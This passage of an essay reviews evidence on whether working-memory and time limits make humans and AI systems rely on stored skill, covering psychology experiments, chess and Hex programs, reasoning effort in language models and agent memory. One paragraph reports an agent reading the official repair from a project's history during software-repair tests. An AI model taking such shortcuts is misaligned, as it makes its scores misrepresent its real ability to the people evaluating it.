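Practice changed the result. Another 23 people played the game without the second task for two days, then did both on the third. For them, the second task had no detectable effect on the balance between planning and caching. They got 83 per cent of the number questions right, against 82 per cent for the untrained group, so they had not ignored the second task. In the group that practised both tasks together, the score under load rose by 0.32 over three days.

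This fits poorly with the idea that a small working memory forces people to fall back on cached values, since practice seems to have freed planning from the limit. But Economides and colleagues mention that trained players may still use caching, by planning at the end of each turn, while the result is fresh, and storing the conclusion for the next choice. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, by Gershman, Markman and Otto, also points to evidence that planning and habit are intertwined and don't simply compete.

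The effect in untrained players is also hard to interpret. The score measures the balance between planning and using cached values, so it falls when planning gets worse, even if people use cached values no more than before. When Economides and colleagues estimated the two influences separately, the second task had clearly weakened planning, but the influence of cached values had not changed significantly. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest change.

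### Learning more than working memory can hold

The two-step game measures how people use what they have stored. The psychologist Anne Collins and her colleagues asked whether a crowded working memory also affects how well people store things.

In *The Tortoise and the Hare*, Collins (2018) had 85 students learn which of three keys went with each picture in a set. Each set had either three pictures or six, and six is more than most people can keep in working memory. Each picture came up about 13 times. After an unrelated task of about eleven minutes, the students took a surprise test on 54 of the pictures, without being told whether their answers were right.

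The students learned the sets of six more slowly and were still making more mistakes on them at the end of learning. On the surprise test, however, they remembered the right key more often for pictures from the sets of six than from the sets of three. This was true of 58 of the 85 students. The difference was larger when Collins looked only at pictures that a student had got right six times in a row at the end of learning.

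Collins explained this by prediction error, the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. Alongside working memory, she assumed a slower process that adjusts its stored value in proportion to this error. In her model the error is

*r* − [*ηW* + (1 − *η*)*Q*]

where *r* is the reward, *W* is the reward that working memory leads the person to expect, *Q* is the slow process's stored value, and *η* is the weight on working memory. Suppose a right answer earns 1, working memory fully expects it, and *Q* is only a third. If *η* is 0.9, because the set is small, the error is about 0.07. If *η* is 0.5, because the set is large, the error is 0.33, and the slow process learns five times as much from the same event. When working memory already has the answer, the reward is no surprise and leaves little behind.

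Brain recordings fit this explanation. In *Working Memory Load Strengthens Reward Prediction Errors*, Collins, Ciullo and colleagues (2017) scanned people during a similar task and found weaker signals of prediction error when the sets were small. In *Neural Index of Reinforcement Learning Predicts Improved Stimulus–Response Retention*, Rac-Lubashevsky, Cremer and colleagues (2023) tested 86 people on sets of one to five pictures. People learned larger sets more slowly but remembered them better later. They also remembered the right key better for pictures that had produced stronger electrical signs of slow learning. Rac-Lubashevsky and colleagues describe the difference in the 2018 experiment as subtle, at about 5 per cent, but their results make it more convincing.

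Another experiment only partly supports this. In *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay*, 36 younger and 42 older adults lost more of what they had learned in small sets than in large ones. But they did not remember the large sets clearly better, and the older adults did slightly worse on them. The whole pattern also has another possible explanation. *Reward learning and working memory* points out that these experiments indirectly vary the spacing of practice. In a set of six, twice as many other pictures separate one appearance of a picture from the next, and people generally remember material better when they space out their practice. Some of the benefit that Collins attributed to a full working memory may come from this spacing instead.

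Her later work complicates the explanation further. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) analysed seven datasets from 594 people. Every picture had two wrong keys, so she could check whether people avoided the wrong key they had pressed more often before. They did when sets were small, but in four of the five datasets that included sets of six pictures, they seemed to learn nothing from their mistakes. The model that fitted best combined working memory with a habit of pressing a key that grew stronger each time a person pressed it, whether or not it was right.

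A habit like that would do no better than chance on its own. It becomes useful because working memory guides enough early choices to the right key, and the habit then repeats them. A person with a smaller working memory might therefore rely more on habit, but that habit would repeat more wrong choices. It is unclear how this fits with the 2018 results, which depended on a slow process that responds to reward. Collins notes that the results of delayed tests still look like ordinary learning from reward.

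In other tasks, load makes people store less. *The effect of load on spatial statistical learning* describes an experiment in which 40 people were shown regular spatial patterns while doing a light or heavy memory task. On a later test where guessing would score 50 per cent, they scored 57 per cent for the light task and 53 per cent for the heavy one, which was not reliably better than guessing. *Multiple components of statistical word learning are resource dependent* reports that people learned less from each encounter with a new word under heavy load. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load*, load made 56 people learn more slowly and choose more randomly, but did not strengthen their built-in bias to act when they expect a reward and hold back when they expect a loss.

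These results matter because Gobet and colleagues think most expertise comes from picking up patterns without trying. They may differ from Collins's results because her extra load came from the material itself, while a separate memory task draws attention away from what people are supposed to learn. Either way, a small working memory can increase the need for a cache and make the cache harder to fill.

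Higher load may also lead people to remember the gist rather than the details. In a study presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025), people chose a path through a branching tree of rewards. Individual rewards had the most influence on what they remembered in small trees, and the total value of a path had the most in large, detailed ones. *Planning favors gist-level ensembles under higher visual working memory demand* (Ying, Mattar and Kiyonaga, 2026) describes a similar shift. Storing one total in place of several values is close to chunking. Both reports are only conference abstracts.

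### Paying people to be fast

The experiments described so far limited memory, but *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off* (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) varied time pressure instead. Volunteers pressed one of four keys whenever its cue appeared on a screen. During six blocks of training, one group earned a bonus for speed and the other for accuracy. The researchers recruited 116 people and analysed results from 90.

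The sequence contained no fixed chunks, but some cues often followed others. After A, the next cue was B 90 per cent of the time, and after B it was C 70 per cent of the time. Someone who treated ABC as one unit could prepare all three presses on seeing A, but the whole run would be right only 63 per cent of the time. In Wu and colleagues' model, chunking is worthwhile if

*w* × response time + (1 − *w*) × error rate

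comes out lower with the chunk than without it. The more weight *w* gives to speed, the longer the chunks the model forms.

People behaved as the model predicted. The group paid for speed responded about 80 milliseconds faster, made more mistakes and formed more chunks. Wu and colleagues identified chunks from runs of unusually quick presses, so faster pressing alone might look like chunking. To guard against this, they compared the groups before and after training, when both had the same instructions. From the first test to the last, the average number of chunks still rose by about six more in the speed group than in the accuracy group. However, Wu and colleagues excluded people in the speed group who were too slow and people in the accuracy group who made too many mistakes, which may have exaggerated the difference.

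This is the cleanest evidence that a limit can cause caching, because Wu and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random and trained both on the same kind of sequence. Another of their experiments shows that chunking also depends on the sequences people train on. They told all 122 participants to be fast and accurate, but trained some on random sequences and others on sequences in which AB or ABC always occurred as a unit. In a later test that was the same for everyone, the groups trained on real units used AB as a chunk more often. Chunks that are always right save time without causing mistakes, so people had a reason to form them even though accuracy mattered. Part of everyone's bonus depended on speed, so the experiment cannot show what people would do with no reason to hurry.

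### Expert speed in StarCraft 2

If chunks make up for slowness, they should explain much of experts' speed in a fast game. Thompson, McColeman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed*, using records of 3,385 games of StarCraft 2, in which players build and command armies in real time. The players spanned eight skill levels, from casual to professional. The weakest took 1,019 milliseconds per action on average, and the strongest took 234.

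Thompson and colleagues estimated that, to produce that difference, chunks might have to grow from about 10 per cent of a player's actions to about 80 per cent, with each chunked action taking a second less than an unchunked one. They then looked for sequences of two to four actions that a player used more often than chance would explain. These chunks made up about 20 per cent of actions at every level of skill and saved no time overall, because a slow first action cancelled out the gain from quicker later ones. Stronger players also used more varied sequences, although the theory predicted that they would rely mostly on a few efficient ones.

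Practice seems to have sped up nearly every action, whether or not it belonged to a chunk. This is evidence against chunks as the source of expert speed, though single actions may still have become automatic. Thompson and colleagues suggest that chunks might free attention for strategy, which would make them a response more to limited mental capacity than to slowness. They also suggest that better players may have found better sequences, which is closer to the better-judgement account. But players did not settle on a common set of sequences, and a typical chunk appeared in only about four games.

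The test may have missed the largest gains from chunking, because even the weakest group had already played for 264 hours on average. The researchers also sorted all actions into seven broad types, and they could have missed long or rare routines. But missed chunks could hardly explain the greater variety of expert play, because a separate analysis that didn't depend on detecting chunks also found this variety.

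### Does a large working memory still help experts?

Meinz and Hambrick (2010) tested the prediction about capacity in *Deliberate Practice Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Explain Individual Differences in Piano Sight-Reading Skill*. Sight-reading means playing a piece from a score without having practised it. Among 57 pianists, practice accounted for about 45 per cent of the differences in performance, and working-memory capacity for a further 7 per cent. Capacity seemed to matter as much to pianists who had practised a lot as to those who had practised little.

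That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that skill fully compensates for limited working memory, but a sample of 57 could easily miss a moderate decline in the importance of capacity. Sight-reading is also a demanding test, because a pianist can store familiar chords and phrases but not the new piece. In 2014, Ericsson replied to this line of research that basic abilities matter mainly early in learning, and that results from people of mixed skill may not apply to the best performers.

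Chess offers some support for his point. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies and found a correlation of about 0.25 between chess skill and short-term memory, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the differences in skill. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was about 0.32 among unrated players and 0.14 among rated players. Partial compensation would produce this pattern, but so would selection, because strong players differ less from one another in both skill and ability, which by itself shrinks correlations. A good memory may also help people learn chess quickly without helping them much once they are strong.

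Training can also make up for a heavy load in other fields, such as working out how likely a woman is to have cancer after a positive scan. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report that about 4 per cent of people solve such problems when the figures are probabilities, compared with about 24 per cent when they are counts of women, which require fewer steps. Working memory is one of the abilities that predict success. Fenwick and colleagues also mention early evidence that mathematically trained people do well even with probabilities. They may have learned methods that lighten the load, although they may also have had better working memory to begin with.

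### Chess with less time and with more

Chess players compete at many speeds, so researchers can compare their skill when they have little time to think and when they have plenty. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied blitz chess tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. This is less than 5 per cent of the normal time, yet blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the differences in players' ordinary ratings.

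Burns's result shows that players who are good when hurried are usually good when they have time. It cannot show how much they gain from thinking, so it doesn't show that four-fifths of chess skill is cached. If every player were exactly 300 rating points weaker at blitz, blitz results would predict ordinary ratings perfectly, even though slow thought would be adding 300 points to everyone's rating.

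*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) compared games at different speeds on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. The faster the game, the less reliably the stronger player won. The paper concluded that slow thought matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. If strong players relied mainly on stored patterns while weaker players had to calculate, time pressure should have widened the gap between them. However, faster games may also have more random blunders.

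In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) had chess players think aloud about tactical problems. They used a chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the player's final choice. Deliberation improved the choices of both experts and weaker players, on both easy and hard problems. This is consistent with Vidulich and Tsang's study, in which grandmasters' average loss per move nearly doubled in fast games.

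Correspondence chess relaxes both human limits much further. Players may have days for each move, and they can write notes and try out moves on a real board, so they need to keep little in mind. Serious players have still collected and studied opening theory, a large body of earlier analysis, much of it on paper or in databases. This fits the view that stored knowledge is useful even to someone with plenty of time. But these players chose slow chess rather than being randomly assigned to it, and most learned their skills in faster games. Many now also use chess programs, so recent games are weak evidence about unaided people.

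Players also seem to plan further ahead as they gain skill. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows by nine columns. They fitted players' choices with a model that searches possible moves and judges the resulting positions by simple features. Lookahead depth increased with expertise, in the laboratory and in a large collection of games played on phones. De Groot had found that chess masters did not look further ahead than weaker players, but chess is so complicated that it is hard to tell from players' choices how far ahead they looked.

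Practice at a board game is unlikely to enlarge working memory in general, since SF's span for letters did not change after he practised memorising digits. The extra depth therefore probably comes from stored knowledge. Players who recognise features quickly and accurately have fewer details to keep track of and can drop bad moves early. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes planning in general this way, with people using stored values and simple rules to help choose which options to consider. If so, stored skill and deliberation grow together in experts, whereas a pure compensation account treats stored skill mainly as a substitute for deliberation.

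### How much of expert caching the limits explain

There is better evidence that time limits increase caching than that working-memory limits do. Wu and colleagues found that paying people to hurry made them chunk more. In Collins's experiments, loading people's working memory made them remember more later, but the spacing of practice may explain part of that effect. In other tasks, load made people learn less. Adding a second task to the two-step game weakened planning but didn't clearly make people use cached values more.

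Working-memory limits do not seem to be the only cause of chunking. People form more chunks when the world contains more real patterns, even when the pressure on memory is the same. In a study by Tosatto and colleagues, baboons chunked a sequence they did not need to remember. Strong chess players still benefit from stored knowledge when they have time to think, and that knowledge appears to help them look further ahead.

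The limits therefore explain a good deal about when people fall back on a stored response, especially in a hurry, but less about why experts build up so much knowledge. Nobody can yet put a percentage on either, because almost all the experiments that changed the limits lasted a few days at most, and some less than an hour, while expertise takes years. A better test would teach beginners a new game over many months. Half would always play quickly and from memory, and the other half would have notes, a board to try out moves on and as much time as they liked. After the same number of games, the second group should have stored far fewer patterns if limits are the main reason experts store so much, but about as many if stored knowledge mainly improves judgement.

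## Does more computation reduce reliance on stored skill? Tests on AI systems

Step 4 of the argument is that a system able to raise its inference compute faces less pressure to cache. This claim combines two questions that could have different answers. The first is whether extra inference compute can replace stored skill, so that a poorly trained system with more time to deliberate does as well as a better-trained one. The second is whether systems with more inference compute end up storing less skill. For example, a chess program that searched for a week before each move might play well with a poor value network, but its developers could still train a good one to make it play even better.

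Researchers can completely switch off a program's calculation, or erase its stored patterns and leave the calculation intact. They can't do either to a grandmaster, so evidence from machines separates the effects of calculation and stored patterns more clearly than evidence from people.

### How AlphaZero turns search into stored skill

AlphaZero is a program that learns board games by playing against itself. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small version built for chess. One neural network acts as both a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value network, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

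Before each move, the program runs a search guided by the network. The search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows a line of play. At each position it already knows, it takes the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average result found so far for that move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *c* is a constant, 1.5 in Braun's program. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A, with a probability of 0.6, 80 times for an average result of 0.10. It has tried move B, with a probability of 0.1, only five times, for an average of 0.20. The formula gives about 0.21 for A and 0.45 for B, so the search tries B next. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program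 adds that estimate to the averages for the moves that led there.

After several hundred visits, the program plays a move, usually one the search visited often. When the game ends, training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of visits each move received, and its value estimates towards the actual result. The new network then guides the search in later games.

In Braun's example, the network at first gives a high probability to a move that wins a pawn. The search finds a dangerous reply for the opponent and shifts its visits to a safer move. Training raises the probability of the safer move, so in similar positions the network will propose it without search. This resembles the switch from counting to remembering in Logan's theory, except that the network can apply what it has stored to positions it has never seen. The next search also starts from better suggestions and can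 find things the previous one missed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how search and the network improve each other in the same way in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero.

Braun's program trained for two and a half days on eight graphics chips. It played 3.25 million games and ran an estimated 100 billion search simulations, and training compressed the results into 6.3 million weights. In a system like this, more computation for deliberation produces better answers to store, which fits poorly with step 4.

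### Chess with and without search

Chess programs, like chess players, have Elo ratings, in which only differences matter. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points means about 64 per cent of the points, and a lead of 400 means about 91 per cent. Ratings from different groups of opponents are not directly comparable.

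Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type. Each played in three forms: the policy network alone, which played its most probable move; the value network alone, which picked the move leading to the position it rated highest; and the full program, which ran 400 search simulations per move.

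| Elo in the tournament | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network, enough to score about 98 per cent against the network alone. Leela's policy network was already 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, yet search still added 566. This suggests that search does more than fill gaps in stored skill, since otherwise it should have added much less to the stronger network. Stored skill still mattered, because Leela with search was 388 points stronger than AlphaZero with the same number of simulations.

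Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer that plays without search. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does search, to score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single machine almost 8,900 days. The transformer learned to predict those scores and reached a rating of 2299 in the tournament. Against people in fast online games it was rated 2895, which is grandmaster level. Most positions in a new game were new to it, so it must have stored something more general than a list of answers. Still, the version of Stockfish that supplied the scores was rated 2711, which implies that it would take about 91 per cent of the points against the transformer. Ruoss and colleagues caution that the programs differed in how they were trained and in how much of each game's history they could see.

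*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) soon reported a slightly better result. Its transformer scored 2347, on a scale tied to the earlier one, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. It had learned from 500 million games that an older program played using search. Both transformers can play without search because other programs had already done a vast amount of it.

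Braun's program gained less from additional search as the number of searches grew. Its rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 searches added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137.

### How much search replaces how much training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the rate at which computation during training and computation at test time can replace each other. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models that differed in size, length of training and size of board. Each model searched 64 nodes, or positions, per move during training. On the largest board, which was 9×9, he then varied the search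 at test time from 1 to 512 nodes and looked for combinations of training and search that played equally well.

Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about fifteenfold test-time compute, until the search was down to a single node. Since 10^1.18 is about 15, strength stayed the same as long as

(search per move) × (training compute)^1.18

stayed the same. A model with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much search per move.

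Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation matches Hubinger and colleagues' model: a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. The better choice therefore depends on how much the program will play. Suppose the original training took as much computation as the search for 100 million moves. Ten times as much training then uses extra computation equal to the search for another 900 million moves, and reduces the search needed for each later move by fourteen-fifteenths. By the break-even rule, the extra training saves computation overall after about 960 million moves. More search is the better choice for someone who wants to play a few games, and longer training is better for a company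 whose program will play billions of moves.

The Hex result is strong evidence that inference compute can replace stored skill over a wide range. But the board was small enough for the best models to play almost perfectly, and every model had learned from games played with search, even those that needed almost no search at test time.

Braun's experiments with compressed networks suggest that substituting search for stored skill gets harder at higher levels of play. One small network, with 13 times fewer weights than the network whose games it learned from, was 291 points weaker when both ran 64 searches per move. It caught up with 850 searches, about 13 times as many. But it could run only 186 in the time the larger network took for 64, because shrinking a network doesn't speed up the rest of the search. At that number, it was still 166 points behind. A similar small network did worse against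 Braun's final model. With 100,000 searches it was rated 2,873, slightly below the final model's 2,925 with 1,000. In another comparison, the gap between a small network and its teacher grew from 176 points at 25 searches each to 258 at 250.

In Braun's program, the network helps decide which moves to examine, so a better network can make each search more useful, and its advantage may grow with more searches. The lookahead bound suggests that the gap should instead shrink with deeper search, but it assumes that the agent finds the best plan of a given length.

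For language models, the amount of training needed to match a given increase in inference compute depends on the kind of training. Developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts showing how the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose with reinforcement learning and with inference compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At those rates, matching a threefold increase in inference compute takes ten times as much reinforcement learning, and matching a hundredfold increase takes 10,000 times as much. These figures are rough because OpenAI left the numbers off the axes for computation.

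Multiplying inference compute by a given factor helps more than multiplying reinforcement learning compute by the same factor, but less than multiplying the compute for ordinary training on text. Epoch AI has estimated that inference compute must grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training compute, whereas Jones's rate for Hex would give 225-fold.

However, a larger multiple doesn't always mean a larger increase in cost. If reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent as much computation as training on text, doing ten times as much raises the total cost of training by only about 9 per cent, whereas tripling inference compute triples the cost of every answer. The first increases in reinforcement learning therefore added little to the cost of training, but another tenfold increase adds far more once reinforcement learning takes as much computation as the rest of training.

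The two kinds of computation also help each other, because reasoning well at length is itself a stored skill that models learn through training. Reinforcement learning somewhat improved answers of a fixed length, but most of the early gain came from models learning to use much longer reasoning well, in one case about 30 times longer.

### Search during training and search afterwards

Tests on chess and Hex may overstate the value of search at test time, because one bad move can lose the game. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested MuZero on eight tasks, including video games, a box-pushing puzzle, simulated robots and Go on a small board. MuZero works much like AlphaZero, but it has to learn how the game responds to its moves before it can search. The researchers compared versions of MuZero that used search for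 different purposes, scoring them on a scale where an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead, in training only | 46.7 |
| Deeper search to produce training targets | 68.5 |
| Deeper search to choose moves during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and search at test time as well | 100 |

An agent that searched throughout training kept about nine-tenths of the full program's performance when it stopped searching. Searching at test time helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, a version of the two-jointed arm task that Sorg and colleagues used. In the other tasks it helped slightly or not at all. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks may not need sophisticated reasoning, so the nine-tenths figure should not carry over to problems that do.

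Searching more than usual at test time did not help overall. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because errors in the learned model of the game built up over longer plans. Planning with a perfect simulator instead of the learned model raised the score by only about 2 points.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the guided search with one that tries every move in turn and uses the value network to compare the results. Performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. In the box-pushing puzzle, the agent did far worse than if it had played the policy network's move without searching. The value network had learned mostly from moves that the policy network favours, so its estimates for other moves were probably poor, and the wider search repeatedly used those estimates. Lookahead cannot make up for bad stored values if it leads the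 agent to the situations where those values are worst.

Another of their tests comes close to measuring whether systems with more computation store less skill. They trained agents with different numbers of simulations per move, then tested them with search switched off. Agents trained with more search generally played better without it, although in many tasks too much search did harm. More computation during training therefore generally led to more stored skill, the opposite of what step 4 would suggest.

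The result depends on a training method designed to store what the search finds. If a developer gives a finished model more inference compute without changing its weights, its stored skill stays the same. A developer could also rely on the extra inference compute and train the next model less, as Jones's exchange rate would allow. Step 4 may therefore describe an option developers have more than a pressure on them.

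### Language models with reasoning on and off

Comparing one language model at different effort settings, or with reasoning switched on and off, shows the effect of extra deliberation while stored skill stays the same.

Some kinds of task gain much more from extra computation than others. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier results and lists arithmetic, algorithms, geometry, formal logic and strategic games among the tasks that benefit. The substitution in step 4 works well for these tasks. For example, a model that has not memorised the product of two four-digit numbers can work it out if it has learned how to multiply.

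Extra reasoning helps much less when a model has trouble seeing. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt. Visual tasks accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved accuracy on them far less than on text and symbol tasks. In a harder visual test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest effort multiplied the cost almost a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent. The model failed to extract the right details from the image, so reasoning about what it did extract helped little. The simulated bird that could plan without limit but could not see distant worms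 had much the same problem. Better vision would probably require training or tools for examining the image.

Factual questions show most clearly how reasoning and stored knowledge depend on each other. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and saw whether it could supply the missing piece. They then asked ordinary questions about the same fact, with reasoning on and off. A model might know, for example, that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to answer when asked which band played its first show there.

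The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but with reasoning off they could not reliably recall 26 to 34 per cent. In models trained to reason, switching reasoning on recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they could not recall directly, compared with at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. The gains were largest for obscure facts and for questions that reversed the original order, which may explain why *Post-Reasoning* puts simple factual questions among those that gain little.

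In this case, extra inference compute mostly helped models use their stored knowledge. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways this happens. Writing more tokens, whatever their content, gives the model more computation before it answers, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. People do something similar when they try to remember a name by going through what else they know about the person.

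Agents with more computation may also search more for answers that somebody else has stored. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models at several levels of effort. One test asked agents to repair faults in real software, where the project's history sometimes contained the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read that repair in 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and in 75 per cent at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent. The official repair was stored outside the model's weights, so these results don't measure how much skill the model had.

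### When longer reasoning does not help

Raising inference compute at will, as in step 3 of the argument, does not always produce better answers. On tasks that a model solved at every level of effort, Sun and colleagues found that the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On a test of command-line work, raising GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort led it to solve five new tasks but fail eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per level, and in a separate test with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce them. The losses are therefore weak evidence that extra effort harms performance.

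*Bench the Weights* (2026) found similarly uneven results when models debugged neural networks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49 per cent at low effort, 35 at medium and 50 at extra-high, which looks more like noise than a trend. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 12 to 24 per cent, probably in part because it stopped too early at the lower settings. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical mechanisms from images, higher effort raised the score of one of OpenAI's Sol models from 59.5 to 74 per cent but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5 to 8. The drop may have occurred because a model that reasons for longer takes in more details of an image and misreads some of them.

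Tasks designed to mislead models give better evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, say, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length about the version with irrelevant numbers. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shorter answers to 30 per cent in its longer ones. The models often reached the simple answer partway through their reasoning, then returned to the irrelevant material.

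In another of their tasks, models had to predict grades from several pieces of information. As they reasoned more, some models shifted from sensible expectations to factors that seemed plausible but were misleading. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed the problem. Their stored expectations were better than the conclusions they reached through longer reasoning, much as an expert's first impression can be better than an elaborate argument against it.

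Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so their results are better evidence that a decline can happen than of how often it does. In ordinary use, most excess reasoning is probably just wasted. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured six models and found that later reasoning steps mostly left accuracy unchanged. When a step did change accuracy, later steps were more likely than earlier ones to lower it.

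A model that learned when to stop would avoid much of this. Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose the right level of effort from a task's description. Starting at the lowest level, and moving up only when an answer failed a check, worked at least as well as always using the highest level. That method needs a reliable way to check answers, which is easy to get for a program with tests but hard for most advice.

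### Agents that research their own records

More computation can also change what a system stores. An agent that works for months builds up a long record of conversations and results, and many memory systems summarise this record before anyone asks a question about it. *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that leaves most of the work until someone asks a question. The system keeps the complete record in folders, with a short summary of each part as a guide. When a question arrives, a language model searches the folders and reads what looks relevant, repeating this as needed up to a limit.

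Raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 steadily improved the answers, with smaller gains towards the end. With a limit of 20, however, the system used a median of only three rounds on three of the four tests, and six on the fourth, where the evidence for an answer was scattered among many distracting documents. It ran out of rounds on fewer than 5 per cent of questions, so it usually had more computation available than it needed.

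On a test of memory for long conversations, the system scored 52.1 out of 100, while the best of four systems that prepare their memories in advance scored 41.2. It took 13.8 seconds to answer each question, longer than those four systems. Step 4 predicts this kind of result. Someone who summarises a record in advance has to guess what will matter later, but an agent with enough computation when the question is asked can avoid guessing.

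The agent still relied heavily on storage, though of a different kind. It needed the complete record, which takes up more room than a summary, and training in how to search. An untrained version scored 48.6 on the same test. On questions about computer code, which the training had not covered, the trained version scored 75.5 per cent and the untrained one 54.1.

The folders and short summaries also helped. When Yan and colleagues replaced them with an unorganised store of the same records, the score fell to 49.1 and the time per question rose to 17.1 seconds. Organising the record took about 80 seconds and saved 3.3 seconds per question, so it saved time overall after about 24 questions.

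## Do stored values behave like stored skills?

A chess program's stored judgements and its calculations both serve the goal of winning, so the program can correct a stored judgement when a long search contradicts it. Values may be different. Someone may at first value money only instrumentally, as a means to other things, and later value it intrinsically, for itself. If this change is a kind of caching, then by step 4 of the argument it should happen less in AI systems with ample computation.

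### A habit, an estimate and a new goal

Suppose a nurse wants to stop work at fifty and spend her time painting. She needs money for that, and she could store what she learns about it in three ways. She might store an action, moving a fifth of her wages into savings every payday, which after some years she does without thinking. She might store an estimate, such as that another £10,000 brings her retirement six months closer, so that she doesn't have to work out her whole future whenever someone offers her an extra shift. Or she might store a new goal, so that she wants a larger balance whether or not it buys her any time to paint.

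An observer could not tell these cases apart for years, since she saves in all of them. The difference appears when her circumstances change, for example if she inherits enough at forty-five to retire at once. If saving is only a habit, the transfers continue until she notices them. If she has a stored estimate, she stops as soon as she thinks about it, because more money no longer brings her closer to painting. If her goal has changed, she keeps saving even after thinking about it, because she now wants the money itself.

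Psychologists use a similar test. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes primary rewards, which evolution built in, from secondary rewards, which animals learn to like because they predict primary ones. A secondary reward loses its power to motivate if the primary reward stops following it. The chance to explore keeps motivating animals even when no primary reward follows, which helped persuade psychologists that animals want to explore for its own sake. By this test, the nurse's liking for money is a stored estimate if it fades once money stops buying her anything, and a changed goal if it lasts.

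### Why a stored estimate leaves the goal alone

The difference between an estimate and a goal also has a mathematical form. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, consider an agent that plans *h* steps ahead and then adds *L*, a stored estimate of how good the final situation is. They show that the agent would make the same choices without this final estimate if its reward *R* for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ became

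*R* + γ*L*(*s*′) − *L*(*s*)

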